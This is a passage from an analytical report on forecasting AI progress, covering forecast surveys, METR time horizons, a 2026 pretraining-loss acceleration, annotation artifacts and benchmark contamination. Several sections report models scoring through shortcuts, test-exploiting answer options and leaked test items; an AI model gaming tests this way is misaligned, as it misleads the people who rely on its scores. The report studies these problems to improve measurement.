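The forecasts for later years were also far too low. The forecasters expected MATH scores not to pass 50% until 2025, but OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% in September 2024. They expected 63.4% on MMLU by June 2023, but GPT-4 had already reached 86.4% that March.

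### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the year, and 421 responded. The research institute Epoch AI, which helped analyze the results, describes the respondents as fairly junior. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, so two of the benchmarks have very different starting scores with and without o3.

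| Benchmark | Tasks | Start | Start after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software issues in Python | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

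On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code that the model starts with and 1 is that of human experts.

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021. However, a forecast can be close to the actual score and still be far off on the rate of progress. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was only seven points too high, but it implied a gain of 16 points over o3's score, when the actual gain was nine. On Cybench, the forecasters expected a gain of 27 points and the models gained 47.

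The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, but most respondents had an advantage. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered after o3's release, so they knew about the jump from 2% to 24%. Earlier respondents had to predict that jump as well as the rest of the year's progress.

Two of the results are uncertain. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher. For OSWorld, Epoch AI first reported 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error.

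Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave. On Cybench, some had judged the tasks hard without extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to hold back good results, because a high score on a hacking test would attract scrutiny. Forecasters have to consider whether companies will publish their results as well as how capable the models will be, since only published scores count.

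On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected fast progress because developers were working hard on the benchmark and reasoning models are well suited to it. Epoch AI finds those arguments sound and is puzzled that scores stopped near 81%. It doubts that flawed problems explain the stall, because separate analyses suggest that only 5% to 10% of them are flawed. All models together had ever solved only 87% of the problems, so for the median forecast to be right, a single model would have had to solve more than all of them combined.

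### Did forecasters do worse on effects than on scores?

The survey also covered two effects of AI outside the benchmarks. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

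The survey gave a starting revenue of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI figures from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, so with the correct starting point they might have forecast as much as $19 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Epoch AI suspects that many people simply picked a low round number for public concern.

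Score forecasts seem to have been more accurate overall than revenue forecasts, but percentages make the difference look larger than it was. Revenue can exceed a forecast by any amount, while a score can't go above 100%. One way to compare them is to use the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks. On Cybench that ratio rose from 0.54 to 4.6, while the forecast score of 62% would have meant a ratio of 1.6. On this scale, the models beat the Cybench forecast by a factor of 2.8, compared with 1.9 for revenue. RE-Bench and FrontierMath are stronger evidence that score forecasts were more accurate, because those forecasts were close on any scale.

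*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted an effect of AI clearly better than it predicted a benchmark score. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published this scenario in April 2025, with numerical predictions for the years up to 2027. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. The scenario also predicted annualized revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion.

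AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 was roughly 65% of the predicted pace across all the group's numerical predictions. The group averaged within categories first because seven of its 15 predictions concerned compute. A plain average gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The grade for a single prediction can also vary widely with the baseline used. One measure of coding ability advanced at 0.66 times the pace on the group's published graph, but that graph contained an error, and the measure advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's model.

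The markers in *AI 2027* for the end of 2026 include a 1.9-fold speed-up of AI software research from the use of AI. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published an estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 (summarised in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. Mowshowitz concludes that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. That may be right, but the two numbers measure different things, since METR compared two periods and the scenario compares research with and without AI. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration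 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran another survey for 2026, which closed in January. Its questions can't be fully scored until the year is over.

### METR's time horizons

Most benchmarks reach their ceiling within a few years, which makes it hard to follow a trend for long. METR tries to avoid this by measuring how difficult a task a model can do. It pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. A curve of this kind is

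P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human completion time, P(t) the model's chance of success and β the steepness of the curve. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the human completion time of tasks that it finishes half the time. With a horizon of one hour and β = 1, for example, a model would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works on them. A model with a two-hour horizon may also consistently succeed on some two-hour tasks and consistently fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

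In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it released a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). It put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or about 4.3 months. The table applies both doubling times to Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 5.3 hours on the new tasks.

| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth in one year | 5.3 hours becomes |
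|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, original tasks | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times | 25 hours |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

Roughly half of the drop from 196 to 131 days comes from leaving out the years before 2023, and the other half from changing the tasks. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. When METR combined the new estimates with its old ones for the earliest models, the doubling time for the whole period was still 196 days. A forecaster therefore has to decide which years and tasks best represent the future, and after one year that choice changes the forecast by a factor of almost five.

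ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested another source of error, uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This suggests that the slope is robust to such errors, but the test kept the set of tasks fixed, and METR's own revision shows that new tasks can have a larger effect.

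Doubling the time a task takes humans may also not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range between 2023, when GPT-4's time horizon was under four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons since 2023 may be due to how little difficulty increased in that range, which would be a reason not to expect the same doubling time at longer horizons.

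Growth in 2025 fell short of what some people had thought possible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August of that year, as developers scaled up reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon was between two and four hours, depending on the set of tasks.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

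The next error went in the opposite direction. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra allowed for faster growth and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40.

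In February METR estimated the horizon of the new Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra abandoned the forecast after less than two months and, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence on its own, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end would have meant almost no progress since Opus 4.5. Cotra gave more weight to results on individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as a compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

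METR's January set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions, and the other times were estimates. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. About four-fifths of the probability in Cotra's original forecast lay above roughly 15 hours, so the test could hardly distinguish between the outcomes she considered most likely. Her forecast was probably much too low, but METR's tasks can't be used to measure by how much.

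Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update added harder material, including more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

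### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss can keep falling after a benchmark has run out of hard tasks, because a model can keep getting better at predicting text until the loss reaches a floor whose level is unknown. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity, the measure Pachocki used, is another name for the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token.

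*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. Growth in the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token rose from about 2% a year to about 17%. A forecast that extended the earlier trend from February to November would have predicted a fall in loss of less than 0.02, while the new trend gives almost 0.12.

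The exact ratio is unreliable because it is based on so few models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) also notes that the test text is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect comparisons if the company didn't correct for it. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, and the token change, at least, came too early to explain a break in 2026.

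The long flat stretch in loss before the break may matter just as much to forecasters. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A forecaster who relied on loss alone would have predicted stagnation, but benchmark scores rose enormously over that period, mostly because of later training and longer reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

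The same forecaster would then have expected scores to start rising much faster in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broad capability measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's MCI, show no such acceleration. To explain this, METR's researchers offer the hypothesis that models differ in how well they turn extra output into better answers.

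In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to separate progress that comes from lower loss from progress that doesn't, using open-weight models. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch index still rose 52% as fast as the best scores in the whole group (95% interval: 35% to 75%). About half the progress would therefore have happened without any improvement in loss. This may not hold for the leading companies' private models, but it fits the view of Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he considers loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

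### Why a trend can break while a scaling law holds

A scaling law links loss to compute, with no reference to the date. A trend over time also depends on how quickly a company adds compute, which can change with its budget, its supply of chips or a failed training run.

Suppose a company's models follow the invented scaling law used earlier. The company starts with 100 units of compute, takes two years to reach 120 and then reaches 1,000 a year later. Its loss falls from 2.46 to 2.44 over the first two years and to 2.20 in the third. The yearly fall becomes about 20 times larger, although all three models lie exactly on the same curve. If compute had grown by a constant factor every year, the same law would have predicted that the yearly fall would gradually shrink.

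Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute within a few months. If so, the steep section partly reflects catching up and may not last. Alternatively, AI may now contribute so much to research that progress has become permanently faster. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI published only dates.

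Better training methods complicate forecasts because they change the scaling law. If a new method makes each unit of compute twice as effective, a law fitted to the old method will predict too high a loss. The developer can train a few small models with the new method and fit a new law before the large run, but an outside forecaster usually learns of the method only when the large model comes out.

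Progress can also speed up at different times at different companies. nostalgebraist (2024) observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Both companies may have gained from the same method at different times. If so, much of Anthropic's recent acceleration would be a one-time change that had already happened elsewhere, and multiplying the two speed-ups would badly overestimate future progress.

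### Which way the errors tend to go

New methods have usually made forecasts too low, as with Minerva, because past trends don't include their effect. Once a method is known, forecasters can make the opposite mistake by expecting it to help everywhere. Epoch AI checked whether progress on four measures of capability accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models. Progress became two to three times faster on three of them but continued in a straight line on the fourth, which is based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on working under such limits.

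A benchmark score is more likely to rise quickly when people work specifically on raising it, but respondents who relied on this to forecast SWE-bench Verified scores still guessed too high. They also needed to consider how much room was left for improvement. Rising from 72% to the forecast 88% requires models to solve more than half of the remaining problems, which may be harder than those already solved or impossible to solve as written. Such a ceiling makes a straight-line forecast too high. On METR's tasks, there were too few long problems to tell how fast the models were improving.

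## How do annotation artifacts mislead a forecast?

Scaling laws and trend lines predict scores on a fixed test. Extrapolating from those scores to a different kind of task fails if they reflect a peculiarity of the test, such as an annotation artifact. This is a pattern that a dataset's makers accidentally left in the data and that reveals the correct answers. A model can score well by learning the pattern, so its score is poor evidence of how it will perform on tasks that lack it.

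### How artifacts arise

The best-known example comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), can't be true (contradiction) or might be true (neutral). To build SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for this task, researchers showed online workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

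*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) found patterns in how the workers wrote their sentences. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so words such as "no", "never" and "nobody" became signs of contradiction. For entailments, workers often replaced a specific word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences, they tended to add a reason or purpose, which made those sentences longer. Even "cat" was a sign of contradiction in SNLI, probably because many of its premises described photographs of dogs.

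Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only words and pairs of words. Without the premise, nobody can know whether a hypothesis follows from it. Yet the classifier was right on 67.0% of the SNLI test items, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35%. Researchers call this kind of check a single-input or partial-input baseline. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found that hypothesis-only models beat always choosing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets.

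A hypothesis-only baseline shows that a shortcut exists, but not that stronger models use it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore retested three leading models on the "hard" items, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. The models had scored 84.7%, 85.8% and 86.5% on all of SNLI, but scored 69.4%, 71.3% and 72.7% on the hard items. Their order stayed the same, so the artifacts had mainly caused an error in the level of the scores. The hard items probably exaggerate this error, because on many of them the cues point to the wrong answer. Scores on items with no cues may lie between the full-set and hard-item scores.

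### Two tests that removed the shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were using another shortcut by assuming that a premise entails any sentence made from its words. "The doctors visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctors" but doesn't imply it. In MultiNLI's training data, they counted 2,158 examples that supported this assumption and 261 that contradicted it. A model that relied on the assumption would be right on about 89% of these examples.

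They wrote a new test, HANS, in which this assumption and two narrower versions of it fail on half of the sentence pairs. They tested four models, including BERT, a Google language model that was among the best at the time and scored about 84% on MultiNLI. All four models were almost always right on the HANS pairs where the assumption holds. On the pairs where it fails, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, as in the doctors example.

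McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, and most of the models did very well on HANS. BERT's score on the ordinary MultiNLI test barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%, so nobody could have told the two versions of BERT apart by their MultiNLI scores, even though they behaved completely differently on HANS. The extra training didn't always carry over to sentence types that were left out of it. BERT did well on some of these and scored 0% on others.

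*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced a test that gave an even clearer result. Each item contains a claim, a reason and two possible unstated assumptions, called warrants, and the model has to choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. The paper concluded that looking at words alone could not solve the task. All but one of the systems in a 2018 competition scored 60% or less, but BERT's best run later reached 77%, only three points below the average for people without training.

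Niven and Kao traced this success to cue words in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019). In 64% of the items, "not" appeared in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. BERT also picked up subtler cues. When Niven and Kao trained it on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, its best run still reached 71% accuracy.

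Niven and Kao cancelled out the cues by adding a negated copy of every item. The wrong warrant in each item supports the opposite claim, so negating the claim makes the wrong warrant right. Each word therefore appeared equally often in right and wrong warrants. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, which is what guessing would give. A forecaster who had extended the earlier rise from 60% to 77% would have expected models to understand arguments soon, but that rise reflected no progress in comprehension. Models like BERT might still be able to learn the task, since it had only 1,210 training examples and the cues were the easiest thing to learn from them.

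### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Artifacts can also come from the way institutions collect data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A model trained on X-rays from both institutions reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

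Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from NIH, so an image's source was a strong clue to whether it showed pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using no other information, gave an AUC of 0.861. The networks could easily learn to identify the source. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two institutions, helped by a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture. When they tested the pneumonia model on each institution separately, so that the source no longer helped, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

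Zech and colleagues confirmed the explanation by varying only how common pneumonia was at each institution. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two institutions and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on new images from the two institutions and 0.641 on images from Indiana. A stronger shortcut therefore improved the result developers normally look at and apparently worsened the result elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise, though, because only 39 of its 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia.

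### Why held-out items don't reveal a shortcut

Developers usually guard against misleading scores by testing on held-out items, which come from the same source as the training data but are new to the model. All the models above did well on such items. The same workers, following the same instructions, had written the training and test sentences, and the same hospitals had supplied the training and test X-rays, so a shortcut that worked on the training data also worked on the test data.

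Freiesleben and Zezulka's three conditions for trusting a score can all hold in such a case. The score is then a good estimate of performance on further items from the same source. It misleads only when someone uses it to predict performance on items from another source, where the pattern is missing or reversed.

A simple model shows what this does to a forecast. Let k be the share of items that an AI system can really solve and q the chance that a shortcut gives the right answer on the others. The score is then

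S = k + (1 − k)q.

Suppose a system can solve 40% of the items on a test with two options, and answers the rest using a shortcut that is right 70% of the time. It will score 82%. On a task without the pattern the shortcut relies on, the system has to guess on those remaining items, so it gets half of them right and scores 70%. If the pattern is reversed and the shortcut is right only 30% of the time, the score falls to 58%.

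The shortcut also makes the score rise more slowly as models improve. When k rises by ten points, the score rises by three points with the shortcut and five without it, because the shortcut already gave the right answer on many of the newly solved items. A forecaster who relied on the benchmark would therefore overestimate capability and underestimate how fast it is improving. The SNLI results fit this pattern, since the best of the three models led the weakest by 1.8 points on the full test and 3.3 points on the hard items.

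The slope error reverses if models are getting better at finding cues. Then q rises while k stays the same, as happened with BERT on the argument test, and the benchmark shows progress that won't carry over to other tasks. Forecasters can't tell from the score alone whether k or q rose. They need a test like HANS, where the two affect the score differently.

### Does a cleaned benchmark predict better?

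Gevers and Daelemans ran the most direct test of whether removing artifacts improves forecasts. They used revised versions of four common-sense benchmarks: WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQa and PIQA. Two of the revisions filtered out bad items, and the other two reworded the originals. The revised benchmarks mostly kept the models in the same order and were no better at predicting performance on other tasks.

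WinoWhat, a reworded version of WinoGrande, was the exception to the stable rankings. It changed the order of the models considerably, and its scores matched those on the task about false beliefs less closely, with a rank correlation of 0.35 compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande.

The table shows whether common-sense scores, original or revised, helped to predict the results of an unseen model family on each task.

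| Task | What it tests | Items | Useful prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a character wrongly believes | 192 | Yes |
| TRIP | Whether a story is physically possible | 100 | Yes |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | Yes, but weaker |
| Implicature | What a sentence suggests without stating it | 121 | On one of two metrics |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | 64 | On one of two metrics |
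| TimeDial | Time and duration in conversations | 60 | Yes, on the only usable metric |
| SARC7 | Types of sarcasm | 100 | No |
| CEI | Social inference | 31 | No |

Even the best prediction on False Beliefs accounted for only 48% of the variation in accuracy between models. Predictions that used model size and unrelated tests, but not the common-sense scores, were worse than guessing the average.

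The benchmarks were a poor guide to choosing a model. On average, a model's rank on a task differed from its rank on a common-sense benchmark by about six places, not much better than the 7.7 places expected if the 23 models were shuffled at random. Choosing a benchmark from the same area as the task, such as social reasoning, didn't reliably help either. Overall, benchmarks and tasks from the same area correlated less well than those from different areas.

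Cleaning a dataset may not make it a better predictor. If an artifact raises every model's score by a similar amount, removing it lowers the scores but keeps the ranking the same, and a prediction based on differences between models hardly changes. A filtered benchmark also has the same kind of items as the original, so it doesn't test anything the original left out. It has fewer of them, which makes its scores noisier. GoldenSwag, the filtered version of HellaSwag, has about 1,500 items, compared with 10,000 in the original.

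Cleaning can also create new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign that the answer is *not* contradiction. They suggested balancing such words across the labels instead, which is essentially what Niven and Kao later did. Cleaning may have created artifacts in GoldenSwag. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to choose answers without seeing the question. It scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, although GoldenSwag was meant to reduce this weakness.

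Gevers and Daelemans's findings may not apply to the strongest current systems. They tested open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, from families released between 2022 and 2024, and none wrote out reasoning before answering. The small task sets make it hard to detect a modest advantage for the revised benchmarks. None of the individual correlations remained statistically significant after controls for model size, model family and scores on unrelated tests, but 23 models are too few to rule out a real connection.

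### How much do artifacts still matter?

BERT learned its shortcuts from the training examples that came with each benchmark. Today's general-purpose models usually take a test without training on such examples, so they have less opportunity to learn its shortcuts. Chandak and colleagues' results suggest that this training matters. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, their small model scored 41% from the options alone after special training but only 23% without it, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

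*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) found that 12 recent models all still scored well above chance on three benchmarks when shown only the answer options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a school science test where guessing gives about 25%. Reasoning before answering significantly improved scores in 25 of 36 comparisons when the models saw the whole item, but in only 15 of 36 when they saw just the options.

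The models may have reached these scores without relying on crude cues. In their written reasoning, models sometimes picked the odd one out, such as the only object that doesn't belong in a kitchen. More often they recalled facts, eliminated false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question on ARC and then chose the right answer, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time. But written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues couldn't rule out that some models had memorized items from their training data.

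In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used this distinction to audit 12 benchmarks. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if models found the answer without the question and could not guess what the question was. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. The share was still 31% on HellaSwag and 23% on Social IQa. Yet removing all the suspect items from the 12 benchmarks did not change the order of ten models, including GPT-5, or move any model's overall score by more than half a point. The audit relied on AI judges, and the best of them agreed with human annotators on 82% of the shortcut decisions, so it probably missed some cases. Even so, crude shortcuts seem to have little effect on comparisons between current models on these tests.

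Answer options are a bigger problem when a forecast is about work that doesn't come with any. Someone who asks a model for a diagnosis or a legal argument rarely supplies a list that contains the right answer, so the model can rarely use its skill at working out a hidden question from the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared multiple-choice and free-answer formats across 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Large models tended to do significantly better when they could reason after seeing the options than when they had to produce the answer themselves. Multiple-choice scores remained a good proxy for free-answer performance only when models did all their reasoning before they saw the options.

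Chandak and colleagues found a similar gap on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Without the answer options, scores fell by more than 20% across the models they tested. Several open-weight models dropped in the ranking, while some commercial chat models rose. The comparison covers only questions that make sense without their options and have a single correct answer. Fewer than half of the questions in GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro together met both conditions, and those that did were more often about science and mathematics.

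## How do leaked answers and faulty test items distort a forecast?

An annotation artifact gives away the answers to a whole class of items. Individual items can also make a benchmark misleading, either because they were in the model's training data or because they are so badly made that a correct answer is marked wrong. Both of these problems affected SWE-bench Verified, which developers and forecasters relied on until early 2026.

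### What a model may have seen

The simplest form of contamination is direct leakage, where the training data contains the test items and their answers. This can happen when a web page quotes them or a public dataset includes them by mistake.

A model may also have seen the material an item was based on. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) separates this from direct leakage by asking whether keeping the benchmark out of the training data would have prevented the exposure. One item in SWE-bench Verified concerns Django, a web framework, and its hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the item, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, which Django's release notes also describe. Removing every copy of the benchmark from the training data would not have removed that knowledge.

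*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that near copies of test items, such as paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic problems, can stay in the training data after a developer has removed the original questions. Near copies are the hardest case to judge because practice on similar problems is also an ordinary way to learn a skill. They distort a forecast only if the improvement on the benchmark doesn't extend to the target task.

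Developers' filters catch mainly direct leakage. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, the developers searched their training data for any run of eight tokens from a benchmark question, extended each match and deleted documents that overlapped heavily. They found little contamination but acknowledge that the search can't find paraphrased or translated items.

### How researchers detect exposure

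A recall probe tests whether a model can supply details of a test item that it could not have worked out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four pretrained models a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other items from the same test set, with their answers and, in one case, a spelling mistake from the original. Over many runs, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of OpenBookQA and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%, 0% and 0.8% of the same benchmarks.

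Leakage is the only plausible explanation for matches on that scale, but a low match rate doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the test items. The researchers counted an item only if the model reproduced the question and the reference answer exactly. ERNIE reproduced just 6.1% of HumanEval+, which is HumanEval with more thorough tests, presumably because the text of its reference solutions differs from HumanEval's. Other detectors check whether a model assigns unusually high probabilities to the test items. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that these do little better than chance when the seen and unseen texts are otherwise comparable. A probe of a model's internal activations also performed close to chance on texts that had appeared only once or twice in training.

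Researchers can estimate how much a model gained from leaked items without proving what it has seen. They write a twin test, made of new items of the same kind and difficulty, and measure how far the model's score drops. The drop includes the gain from any exposure to the original items, including near copies. A mismatch in difficulty between the two tests makes the estimate less accurate.

Researchers can also compare a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff. This takes less work than writing matching items, but newer items may be harder or easier for reasons unrelated to leakage. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) mentions a related benchmark on which a model did better on the later items, but there were few of them and they may have been easier.

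### GSM1k, a twin for a school maths test

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known twin test. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, they had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models, and matched the two sets on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People trying to pick the new problem out of a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier.

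The table gives the drop from GSM8K to the new test, GSM1k. A negative number means the model did better on the new problems.

| Model family | Models | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Yi (chat models) | 2 | 3.5 to 8.0 |
| Phi | 6 | 1.1 to 6.3 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 1.1 to 6.2 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | −0.1 to 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | −1.2 to 0.9 |
| Claude | 4 | −2.2 to 0.9 |
| Gemini | 4 | −3.8 to 0.6 |

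Sampling error alone could produce a drop of almost four points for a model that solves about half the problems, so the pattern within a model family is more informative than any single result. The drop also depends on the prompt's wording. With a different prompt, it shrank from 5.4 points to 1.3 for the smallest Llama 3 model and grew from 0.5 to 3.5 for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Zhang and colleagues still found that mostly the same families did worse on the new problems.

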